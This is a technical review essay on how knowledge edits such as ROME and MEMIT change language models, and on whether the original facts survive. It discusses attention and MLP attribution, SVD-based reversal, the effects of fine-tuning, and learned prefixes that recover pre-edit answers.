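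They also tried ranking the edited weights by their own size. Zeroing the largest 40% in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in Llama, reversed the edit to a similar degree and worked far better than resetting the same weights to their values before the edit. If the old answer returned because the edited layer had regained its original content, resetting should have worked at least as well. The support for the old answer therefore probably comes from outside those weights, either from the rest of the matrix or from other layers. Redundant storage would produce this result, though the model may also be inferring the answer from clues such as a French-sounding name.

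The mask mostly leaves the largest changes alone. Only 18% of the weights it zeroes in GPT-2 XL are ones that ROME had changed a lot. The zeroed weights cluster in a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions. One dimension lost 74.6% of its weights, while most kept more than 90%. The edit had altered the values in the most heavily pruned dimensions, and the mask brought those values closer to what they had been before the edit, through the later layers.

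Holmov and colleagues take this as a sign that all edits rely on a shared mechanism. But ROME's formula alone should produce some regularity. Every edit to a given layer uses the same table C of key statistics and the same kind of search for a value, so the updates should resemble one another even when the facts differ. The mask shows that they do resemble one another in a way that affects the answer, but not that the resemblance has anything to do with attention.

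Holmov and colleagues conclude that overattention sustains an edit, based on how the layer readings changed under the mask. In GPT-2 XL, the spike at the edited layer disappeared and the later attention contributions fell, while the other MLP contributions stayed close to those in the unedited model. In Llama 3.2, the late attention spike and the MLP spike just after it both disappeared. But attention heads can only pass on what earlier layers supply, so removing the new answer's signal at its source would reduce how much of it the heads contribute, even if they had been attending normally.

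Another experiment tests whether edits need the weights that the mask removes. When ROME made its edits with the mask in place, its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with a similar drop across relations. Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME can't bypass the blocked weights. But ROME has little opportunity to do so, because it changes a single matrix by a fixed formula, and the mask was trained against exactly such changes. The researchers don't report what a random mask of the same size would do. They also didn't try editing a different layer of the masked model, the obvious way to avoid the mask, since Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at nearly every layer. The result is good evidence that ROME edits at this layer depend on these weights, but much weaker evidence of a limit on locate-then-edit methods in general.

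### Do the heads attend too much?

An attention head's output depends on how much weight the head gives each position and on the vector at that position. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.5, and the subject's vector has a score of 1 for some answer. The head then contributes 0.5 to that answer. If an edit raises the score to 10, the contribution rises to 5 even though the weight hasn't changed. Holmov and colleagues measured only the outputs of attention layers, so they can't tell whether a larger output comes from a larger weight or a higher score.

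Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the attention weights while studying a side effect of editing, in which the model gives the new answer to prompts that call for a different one. After a ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York", or place the Louvre in New York if the prompt has just mentioned the tower. On questions about the subject's other attributes, the share of cases in which the correct answer beat the new one fell from 79.7% to 11.9%.

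The more the final token's attention shifted after the edit, the more probable the misplaced answer became, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on the two kinds of prompt. The shift toward the subject's last token mattered most. The researchers then ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle-to-upper layers. This cut the probability of the misplaced answer by 54% on one kind of prompt and 90% on the other, so overattention in the literal sense does cause many of these errors.

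Two of their experiments address whether extra attention to the subject also makes the edit succeed on its own prompt. The first added a penalty to the search for the new value whenever a head at the final token attended to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer had before the edit. For ROME on GPT-J, the penalty lowered the new answer's average probability from 99.4% to 99.3% on the edit prompt and from 76.9% to 53.7% on paraphrases. Extra attention seems to help an edit carry over to new wordings, but the edit can succeed on its own prompt without it, or at least without the excess that the penalty discourages.

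In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and kept ROME's search from lowering its loss through the attention weights, though it could still change the information the heads take from the subject. In about half of the edits, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%, and all of these edits succeeded. In the other half, the success rate fell to 71.4%, from 98.4% with ordinary ROME. Facts that were harder to edit this way tended to be those for which ordinary ROME shifted attention more, with a correlation of 0.75.

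These results fit a weaker version of the overattention claim. Some facts are hard to edit unless the heads attend more to the subject, and for about half of them a stronger signal at the subject is enough. The test used GPT-2 XL, the model with the best evidence for the original claim, so a difference between models can't explain why the results don't support the stronger version.

An edit could also overwhelm the old answer by adding much larger vectors to the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and found that the edited matrices grew with every update. With MEMIT, their norms (a measure of a matrix's overall magnitude) grew to more than ten times their original values. Before editing, layer 8's output made up about 1% of the summed lengths of all the vectors added to the residual stream. Afterward its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and nearly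 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's five edited layers together made up 85%. The researchers call this "importance hacking" and argue that it lets the edited layers override the rest of the model's contributions, which normalisation then makes comparatively small.

This would be suppression without any change in attention. But it comes from thousands of accumulated edits, and a single edit may not have the same effect. The researchers' remedy also shows that edits can hold without this growth. When they limited how far the matrices could move from their original values and ended the search for each new value earlier, the shares stayed close to those of the unedited model, and 88.8% of the edits to Llama 3 8B still held after 10,000 changes, compared with 49.7% for ordinary MEMIT.

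The search can be stopped as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one in every context used for the search. With a batch version of ROME, this lowered the average probability of an edited fact in Llama 3 8B from 99% to 61%, not far above the 49% for facts learned in training. Much of the unusually large signal in edited models may therefore come from continuing the search long after the new answer has become the most probable.

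### What changes between the unedited and the edited model

Cao and colleagues approached the same question with a different measure. For each attention and MLP layer, they calculated how much its output changes the log-probability of an answer when it joins the residual stream at the final token:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the component, c is the component's output, and y is either the old or the new answer. For each edit, ΔC is the value of C after the edit minus its value before. A positive ΔC means that the component favours the answer more after the edit.

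They applied it to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with 16 worked examples. For each method they averaged about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, using only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly.

In successful edits of both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, most of the gain for the new answer came from attention in the middle-to-late layers. In the middle layers, attention and MLP layers both reduced support for the old answer. MLP layers gave the new answer modest support in Llama 2 7B but almost none in GPT-2 XL.

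The pattern was much the same for in-context editing, which leaves every weight intact and so can't have overwritten anything. Attention in the late layers still brings the new answer to the final token, and the old answer weakens. We therefore can't tell from the same readings after a ROME edit whether the old association survives in full or is gone.

Attribution of this kind only observes the model, so Cao and colleagues ran a causal test. They shifted the internal vectors of unedited models, during the run, toward those associated with the new answer. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, shifting the attention outputs produced the new answer for 98% of facts, compared with 3% for the MLP outputs. In layers 13 to 31 of Llama 2 7B, the figures were 94% and zero. Shifting attention in only the first 17 layers of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer for under 1% of facts. Changing attention outputs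 in the later layers is therefore enough to install a new answer, while changing MLP outputs is not. These results do not establish what the MLPs contribute to the old answer.

The studies agree that the new answer strengthens through the later attention layers. Holmov and colleagues measured this in its score, and Cao and colleagues in its log-probability. Yao and colleagues had already observed it in 2024, in the ROME edit that made GPT-2 Medium name Intel as the creator of the Platform Controller Hub. "Intel" rose gradually over several layers and reached the top rank by layer 15, which contains the head that switched its output from "controller" to "Intel". When they fine-tuned the first MLP layer instead, that layer alone added more than 10 to the score for "Intel", which took the top rank immediately.

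Their example provides little evidence about suppression, because Intel did create the Platform Controller Hub and the unedited model lacked that fact, so there was no correct old answer to suppress. They also changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and asked for the capital of his home country. The model answered "China" because a head that had previously extracted the final answer now extracted the edited one. A head can evidently pass on the new answer even when it doesn't answer the question, as also happened with the colour question about the Eiffel Tower.

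Xie and colleagues found late attention heads that promote the old answer after certain prefixes, so late attention doesn't inherently promote new answers. The heads seem to pass on whatever information dominates the positions they attend to. On a plain prompt, that is the information the edit has written at the subject.

### Whether the MLP layers still support the old answer

The studies disagree about the MLP layers. Holmov and colleagues report that these layers still encode the original fact and that only attention blocks it. Cao and colleagues find that MLP layers help suppress the original answer. Both teams tested ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, so the conflict there can't come from using different models or editing methods. Differences in how they measured can explain much of it.

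One team measured raw scores and the other log-probabilities, and these can give opposite results for the same layer. Suppose that before some MLP layer, the old answer "Paris" has a score of 2 and the only other candidate, "Rome", has a score of 0. The probability of "Paris" is then 88%. If the layer adds 1 to "Paris" and 4 to "Rome", the score of "Paris" rises to 3 but its probability falls to 27%, so the layer supports the old answer by the first measure and suppresses it by the second. Both results are correct, because the raw score of "Paris" doesn't depend on the score of "Rome" and its probability does.

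Cao and colleagues also report a change from the unedited model. If a layer used to add 3 to the old answer and now adds 1, its ΔC is negative even though it still supports that answer. The suppression they describe may therefore be a loss of support, with no layer subtracting from the old answer.

The choice of facts probably matters too. Cao and colleagues kept only facts that the model knew. Holmov and colleagues averaged over facts to which the unedited GPT-2 XL gave a mean probability of 4.5%, so it can't have known many of them. An edit can't reduce a layer's support for a fact if there was none to begin with, so including unknown facts would hide a real drop. The two studies may also have measured different token positions. Cao and colleagues read the final token, but a spike at the layer that ROME edits would be expected mainly at the subject's last token, where the edit writes. Holmov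 and colleagues don't specify which position they read.

This resolves only part of the conflict. If MLP layers in GPT-2 XL hardly promote the new answer, their negative effect on the old answer can't come from raising the new one. They must be adding less to the old answer than before, or more to some other words. The first seems more likely, because the edit has altered the residual stream that the later MLPs receive. I therefore expect a fair comparison on known facts to show that MLP support for the old answer shrinks after an edit, though nobody has yet measured by how much in raw scores.

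The choice of model may still explain a smaller difference in how much MLP layers support the *new* answer. They barely support it in GPT-2 XL, but they support it to some extent in Llama 2 7B. The late MLP rise in Llama 3.2, which disappeared along with the attention spike before it, also suggests some support, if the readings for that model can be trusted.

If the later MLPs support "Paris" less on a plain prompt, they have not necessarily lost the association, since their unedited weights may produce "Paris" again when the input changes back. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes prompts on which this could happen. When a question names the subject, the model retrieves the fact at the subject's position, using shallow MLP layers. When the same fact is an unstated middle step in a longer question, the model retrieves it at the last token,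 using deeper MLP layers that the edit did not change. PMET edits carried over much better to questions that named the subject. The deeper layers could plausibly still store "Paris", although low accuracy on questions with the unstated step doesn't show that the model went back to its old answer.

A direct test would use facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. The experimenter would record the raw score that each later MLP layer gives the old answer, the new answer and a control word of the same type, before and after the edit, then remove those layers' outputs one at a time. If the new answer "Rome" gains a larger lead over the old answer "Paris" without a layer's output, that layer was still supporting "Paris".

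## Recovering old facts by changing the edited weights

Restoring saved weights or making a second edit can bring back an edited model's old answer, but neither shows what the edited model retained. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then edited them again to put the old answers back. They conclude that edits can be reversible, judging by the model's behaviour and not by whether its weights return to their exact values. But the second edit supplies the old answer, so it could also succeed in a model that had lost the fact.

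A more informative test uses only the edited model. The mask that Holmov and colleagues trained nearly met this condition, but they used the original answers to train it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) undid edits without having the original weights or the original answers, and without knowing which fact had changed.

### Removing the strongest components

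Their method applies singular value decomposition to the edited matrix, which gives components with output directions u, input directions v and strengths σ:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

It removes an edit as follows:

1. ROME has added a single component of this kind to the matrix. The component has to be strong for the new answer to win, and it can be stronger than anything the layer learned in training.
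2. The decomposition sorts the components by strength, which puts the update at or near the top.
3. The method deletes the first k components and replaces the edited matrix with the sum of the rest.
4. The model then runs as usual, with all its other weights unchanged.

Youssef and colleagues checked the second step by comparing the top components with the true update. In GPT-2 XL, the first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update, where 1 means the same direction. In GPT-J, the first two components had similarities of 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama 3 8B, no component had a similarity above 0.37, and the update was spread over several components, so reversing the edit requires deleting more components.

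ROME's formula shows what the deletion leaves behind. Deleting the first component makes the matrix ignore the part of a key that lies along v₁. The update also responds to only one direction in a key, C⁻¹k*. If the two directions coincide, the deletion cancels the update exactly:

W' − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ = W(I − v₁v₁ᵀ)

The right-hand side is the original matrix W without its response to one input direction. (If the output directions coincide instead, the result is W without one output direction.) Any support for the old answer then comes from the layer's response to the rest of the key, which the edit did not change. Deletion is a stronger test than scaling the update down, because scaling also restores the layer's original output along the edited direction.

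In the worked example, the replacing edit produced the matrix [[0, 2], [4, 0]]. Its strongest component is the 4, and deleting it leaves [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. The edited key lies entirely along the deleted direction, so it now returns (0, 0), which removes the new answer without restoring the old one. The key (0.3, 1) returns (2, 0), which gives the old answer. In a real layer, C⁻¹ tilts the update away from k*, so part of k* normally remains after the deletion, and other layers can add support for the old answer.

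### How often the old prediction returns

Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 ROME edits per model, 10 for each of 31 kinds of relation in CounterFact. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table gives the best result for each model, with the last column calculated from the other two.

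| Model | Components deleted | Matches unedited model (%) | New answer remains (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

The researchers chose the best number of components to delete, k, after seeing the results, which someone without the unedited model could not do. The choice matters little in GPT-2 XL, where deleting one component reversed 87% of edits. In Llama 3, deleting one component reversed only 5%.

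As with the mask, reversing an edit can restore the unedited model's output without recovering a fact. One edit made MTV the answer to "Last Comic Standing was released on". The unedited GPT-2 XL continues that sentence with "DVD in the US on", and so does the model after reversal. This counts as a success, although the continuation doesn't include a television network.

In every model, the method removed the new answer more reliably than it restored the old prediction. This could be because the edit overwrote part of the old association, so that removing the new answer left no definite answer in its place, as at the edited key in the worked example.

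But deletion also does damage, because the strongest components contain some of what the layer learned in training. This is clearest in edits with MEND, which uses a separately trained network to make its weight changes. In GPT-J, deleting one component from each edited matrix left the new answer in only 0.8% of cases and restored the old prediction in 71%. Deleting a second component cut the restored share to 11%. The edit was the same in both cases, so the extra failures must come from the deletion. Deletion also changes the output of unedited models. On 100 passages from Wikipedia, the unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations as k went from 0 to 15, where 1 would mean no change.

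Reversal can also bring a model's predictions close to the original without restoring the top token. Youssef and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and those of the unedited model, before and after reversal. For GPT-J, it fell from 11.6 to 0.22, so the probabilities were close to the original overall even though the top token differed in a fifth of cases. For GPT-2 XL, it fell from 6.0 to 0.01. This is strong evidence against complete overwriting in GPT-2 XL, because the restored predictions include the old answer's probability and the method had no outside information from which to rebuild it.

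The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5, where the divergence fell only from 9.0 to about 1.6. The new answer remained in a quarter of cases, so the method had not removed the edit there. These failures don't show whether the old association survived.

These results come from changing the edited model's weights, which a user who can only type prompts cannot do. The old mapping can survive in the rest of the matrix and the network even if no prompt recovers it from the edited model as deployed.

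### Edits that are harder to remove

Reversal became harder when an edit changed several matrices. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal rate was 75% in Mistral 7B, after deleting 54 components from each edited matrix, and 55% in Qwen2.5. With 1,000 MEMIT edits made in one batch, the rates fell to 67% in Mistral 7B and 47% in Qwen2.5.

AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that other facts hardly use, and its updates are not among the top-ranked components of the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues had to delete 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited matrix of GPT-2 XL to reach their best recovery rate, 81%. In Llama 3, they deleted 2,162 of 4,096 and reached 64%.

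Llama 3 had lost the stronger half of the components in five matrices, but it still returned to its old prediction in most cases. Much of the support for those predictions must therefore lie in the weaker components or in other layers, so a successful reversal doesn't necessarily show that the edited matrix still stores the old fact. This fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

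### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the top components undoes every edit in a matrix, including any that the model's owner wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits without disturbing the rest. Their method requires knowing which facts to reverse, but it uses no information about the other edits and does not need the original model.

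The method shrinks individual entries in the components' direction vectors instead of deleting whole components. It multiplies each entry by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, and then rescales each vector to its former length. Training adjusts the gates to bring the model's predictions on the chosen facts closer to those of the edited model with all the top components deleted. A penalty discourages changes to the layer's output at any token other than the subject's last one. Training also adds small random changes to the key so that the reversal also works for other wordings.

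Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and reversed 50 of them at once. The table shows their results for ROME on reworded prompts. For the 50 reversed edits, it shows how often the model's next token matched the unedited model's. For the other 50, it shows how often the next token matched the edited model's, so a high score means that the edits stayed in place.

| Dataset and model | Chosen facts, before reversal (%) | Chosen facts, after (%) | Other edits, selective reversal (%) | Other edits, all top components deleted (%) |
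|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 21 | 96 | 74 | 21 |
| CounterFact, Mistral 7B | 31 | 84 | 90 | 31 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 28 | 76 | 84 | 31 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | 6 | 97 | 77 | 4 |
| zsRE, Mistral 7B | 39 | 95 | 93 | 37 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 3 | 73 | 87 | 4 |

Edits spread over several layers were harder to separate. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, agreement was 59% on the chosen facts and 55% on the others. Reversing one edit at a time disturbed the other edits much less than reversing 50 together.

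The researchers compared their method with a simple alternative, using AlphaEdit to change the chosen facts back toward the reference model's predictions. On CounterFact, the alternative preserved the other ROME edits better than the gates did, with 85% agreement in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Llama 3. On zsRE, it preserved 47% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 77% for the gates.

Jiang and colleagues infer that each edit occupies a small, separable part of the top components if there aren't too many edits. The results support this for ROME. They provide less evidence about whether old facts survive, because the gates learn from a reference model that has already recovered many of the old predictions. The reversal is also weaker on the exact prompts used for editing. For Mistral on CounterFact, the KL divergence from the unedited model fell from 7.2 to 1.4 on those prompts, compared with 0.1 on the rewordings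 used to train the gates.

One of their checks did not change the edited weights. They supplied the first token that the unedited model would have produced and let the edited model continue, to a maximum length of ten tokens. After ROME edits to Llama 3, the two models never agreed on the first token, but when the edited model was given the original's first token, they agreed on 54% of the tokens that followed. So an edited model can often continue as the original would have. But the first token may reveal most of the old answer, and any fluent model would continue many sentences the same way.

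### Whether fine-tuning brings the old answer back

Fine-tuning also changes an edited model's weights, but instead of targeting one answer, it trains the model on many examples of a task that may have nothing to do with the edited fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to edits when the model is later fine-tuned on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They tested 254 configurations, varying the model, the editing method, the number of edits and the form of fine-tuning. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA or DoRA, which train small additions to the weights.

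Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B on zsRE, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, fine-tuning all the weights reduced it only from 100% to 99%. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit changes the weights in directions that have little effect on the fine-tuning loss, so fine-tuning can alter the weights freely in those directions.

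A lost edit does not mean that the old answer has returned. The researchers give three examples of edits that fine-tuning erased:

- The unedited model placed Laurent Cars's employment in Paris and the edit moved it to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London".
- An edit changed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and fine-tuning brought back "India".
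- The model first assigned Ramalinaceae to the family Lamiales, then to Lecanorales after the edit. After fine-tuning it simply repeated "Ramalinaceae".

They observe that the replacement is often a more common word of the same type, but do not count how often the original answer comes back.

The CounterFact scores are indirect evidence of recovery because they measure how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable for about 22% of facts before any edit and for all of them after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Updating all the weights brought the figure back to 22%. In Llama 2, the same treatment lowered it from 99% to 49%, still well above the unedited model's 20%. The old answers seem to have regained their usual advantage in GPT-2 XL but not in Llama 2. Even GPT-2 XL may be giving a third answer, as it did for Laurent Cars.

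Fine-tuning sometimes had the opposite effect and made a failed edit work. After a batch of edits, one model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue instead of the intended "English". After fine-tuning on unrelated data, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that other edits in the batch had suppressed the new answer and that fine-tuning weakened those edits.

An edit also depends on layers that it did not change. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered the success rate from 100% to 57.8%, and fine-tuning only the other layers lowered it to 60.3%. The researchers report that fine-tuning all layers did less harm, leaving 90.6%, but this comparison is doubtful because their main results give 49–57% for the same model, method and number of edits. Even so, the drop to 60.3% shows that an edit can fail when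 the edited weights are unchanged.

### Facts that fine-tuning hides

Fine-tuning can also hide facts that nobody edited. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, using small eight-layer transformers that they trained from scratch so that they knew exactly which facts each model had learned.

The researchers first trained the models on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. Each group's answers came from a different half of the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group fell to 12% in a model without MLP layers and 54% in a model with them. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, although no fact about the first group appeared again. Later it slowly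 declined.

The old facts came back, so the training had not erased them. At the low point, the model without MLP layers still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in the same half for 86% of the old facts. Palit and colleagues found that learning the new facts had moved the internal vectors for all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The vectors kept their positions relative to one another, but answers from the other half now ranked above the correct ones.

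To test this explanation, the researchers calculated the change in each weight matrix in the transformer layers since fine-tuning began, and subtracted the strongest component of that change from the matrix. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size. They repeated the test in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, using 422 CounterFact prompts on which it had scored 87% before fine-tuning.

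| Model and stage of fine-tuning | Old facts recalled (%) | Strongest component removed (%) | Random component removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model without MLP layers, low point | 12 | 57 | 12 |
| Small model with MLP layers, low point | 54 | 100 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 1B, invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 1B, real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

The random control shows that not just any disturbance of this size brings the old facts back. The removal also reduced recall of the new facts. In OLMo 2 at step 400, recall of those about real products fell from 100% to 66%. But the removal did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training, since the model recalled 79% of the old facts afterward, compared with 72% when training had first reached 66% on the new ones.

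Unlike the reversal of edits, this method needs the weights from before fine-tuning to calculate the change, so it partly rebuilds the old model with outside information. The recovery that happened during training used no such information, so it is better evidence that the facts were still there.

An edit also differs from the training that Palit and colleagues studied because it gives a particular subject a conflicting answer. The facts they restored were about people and things that the new data never mentioned, and had become inaccessible as a side effect. The shared shift explains how thousands of unrelated facts can disappear and return together, but an edit resembles the other kind of change they measured, which was specific to each fact. Those changes kept accumulating as fine-tuning went on, and removing the strongest component helped less and less. After 1,200 steps in the model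 without MLP layers, removing it raised recall of the old facts only from 29% to 37%.

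## Recovering old facts with a learned prefix

If an old answer returns after an edited model's weights are changed, the change itself may have rebuilt it. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser and colleagues kept the edited weights fixed and changed only the input. They trained one short prefix to make an edited model return its old answers, put it in front of every question, and tested it on facts not used in training. Because the prefix is the same for every fact, it can't name each answer, as the prefixes of Xie and colleagues did. But it may still supply some information of its own, because it was trained on old answers.

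### How the training works

The prefix consists of 16 extra vectors placed before the prompt's token vectors, and they don't have to correspond to any real token. Gradient descent adjusts the 25,600 numbers in these vectors for GPT-2 XL, or 65,536 for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B.

The researchers used 1,000 CounterFact facts for training and another 1,000 for testing. They edited both sets with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE and CoME, and learned a separate prefix for each combination of model and method. On the test facts, the edits had an efficacy of 85% to 97%.

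The training loss has four terms:

- The recovery term rewards a high probability for the original answer.
- The preference term rewards a clear lead of the original answer over the new one.
- The fluency term penalises the prefix for changing the model's predictions on ten ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with the edits.
- The distillation term pulls the edited model's predictions toward those of the unedited model.

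Training therefore uses the old answers and the unedited model, but only for the training facts. The unedited model's predictions are not essential for recovery. For MEMIT edits, the recovery term alone gave recovery rates of 74.5% to 82%, compared with 79% to 84% for the full loss. Distillation mainly protects the model's general abilities. Without it, the prefix multiplied GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text by 7.3, compared with 1.7 for the full loss.

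### What the recovery rate counts

A fact counts as recovered if the edited model, with the prefix, has the same top next token as the model before editing. This measure comes from Holmov and colleagues, whose edited models matched their unedited versions in 0.3% to 14.4% of cases without any intervention. With the learned prefix, the match rate averaged 80.07%. The table averages the published rates over the five editing methods and includes the baseline, which is the mask of Holmov and colleagues.

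| Model | Prefix, same editing method (%) | Prefix, different editing method (%) | Text prefix (%) | Mask, same editing method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.6 | 76.4 | 52.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-J | 79.2 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4 | 80.8 | 46.2 | 66.8 |
| All three | 80.1 | 78.5 | 49.0 | 73.1 |

Even CoME's edits, which are meant to remove the old knowledge first, were about as easy to reverse as MEMIT's (80% and 81%). PRUNE's edits were the hardest to reverse, at 75%.

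A prefix trained on one method's edits worked almost as well on another's. This is not very surprising, because all five methods, as the researchers ran them, compute keys and values the way MEMIT does and change the same layers. They differ only in how they turn the result into a weight update. The study did not include ROME or fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether a prefix would transfer to a method that works differently.

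The text version replaces the free vectors with a string of 16 ordinary tokens found by an automated search. The search requires the old answers and access to the model's internals, but anyone can then paste the finished string into a text interface. The text version recovered 49.0% on average, ranging from 43% to 56%.

These figures do not measure the share of true facts recovered. By a strict count, the unedited models began their continuations with the correct answer for only 14.6% of facts in GPT-2 XL, 19.5% in GPT-J and 29.1% in Llama 3. If this count used the same test facts, the prefix could have restored a correct first word for at most 29.1% of them in Llama 3, although the recovery rate for MEMIT edits is 84%. The other matches must be wrong answers, alternative wordings or lead-in words. For example, one model completed "Boeing KC-46 is a product of" with "the Boeing Company",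 and a match on "the" would not show that the prefix had recovered the company's name.

### What the prefix changes inside the model

Baser and colleagues then measured the length of the vector that the edit adds at the subject's last token in each edited layer of the MEMIT-edited models. With the prefix, the total over these layers fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

ROME's formula allows a learned prefix to recover old facts, since text before the subject changes the key that the edited matrix receives. Unlike scaling the update down, which partly restores the original weights, adding a prefix leaves the edited weights unchanged.

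But the write fell by about as much for the facts that the prefix failed to recover, so a weaker write is not enough to bring the old answer back, though it may be necessary. The key may have turned away from the direction the edit responds to, or it may have become smaller overall, and the measurement can't distinguish the two. A smaller key would also weaken the layer's original output, including any support for the old answer. Comparing the drop in the edit write with the drop in the original matrix's output would tell these cases apart.

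Ordinary text in front of a question seldom brings back the old fact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, put random passages before the edit prompts of a MEMIT-edited Llama 3 8B. In 92% to 95% of cases, the model still gave the new answer and did not mention the old one. However, vectors that match no real token could be more disruptive than text. Baser and colleagues don't report results for a random prefix of the same size, which would be the fair comparison.

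They next used the logit lens to track the old answer's probability through the layers. In the edited models, it fell in the later layers. With the prefix, it rose there, at about the same depth as in the unedited model, and ended up higher than in the unedited model. Cancelling the edit would only have restored the original probability, so the prefix must also be pushing the model toward the old answer.

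In the last comparison, the edited and unedited models received the same prefix. It raised the cosine similarity between their final-layer vectors at the last token from 0.80 to 0.993 in GPT-2 XL, from 0.68 to 0.991 in GPT-J, and from 0.66 to 0.987 in Llama 3. The vectors may have become this similar only because the prefix pushes every prompt toward the same region. Measuring the similarity between the vectors for two different facts under the same prefix would show whether it does.

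The near-identity is also hard to reconcile with the recovery rate. In the unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of continuations that begin with the correct answer from 29.1% to 71.8%. The prefix must therefore have changed the first word for at least about 43% of facts, so the unedited model's output with the prefix can match its output without it on at most about 57%. An edited model that behaves almost identically should match that original output about as often, yet its recovery rate was 84%. The two tests may have used different facts or prompts, or the recovery test may have given the prefix to both models. Baser and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. They say their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism.

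### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

The gain in the unedited models is the biggest complication for the study's main inference, because it means the prefix must do something besides undoing edits. Averaged over the three models and the prefixes from all five methods, the share of continuations that another language model judged correct rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. The mask, by contrast, usually made recall slightly worse.

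Some of the gain comes from format. The strict count, which includes only continuations that begin with the reference answer, rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%. Roughly two-fifths of the correct answers without a prefix came later in the continuation or in different words, compared with less than a tenth with a prefix. The prefix evidently makes a model give its answer immediately, which helps when the continuation stops after 32 tokens.

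The prefix may also help models reach facts that they hold but don't normally produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common such facts are. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- A fact is *encoded* if the model can supply the answer when it sees the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The passage can end in the unfinished sentence or in a direct question, and one success is enough.
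- A fact is *known* if the model answers four separate questions about it, two in the direction of the passage and two in reverse, without the passage.

In both tests, more than half of the model's gradable responses have to be correct.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read, but directly recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of these encoded facts, respectively. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mostly produced better guesses, although a model that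 lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed for a good guess.

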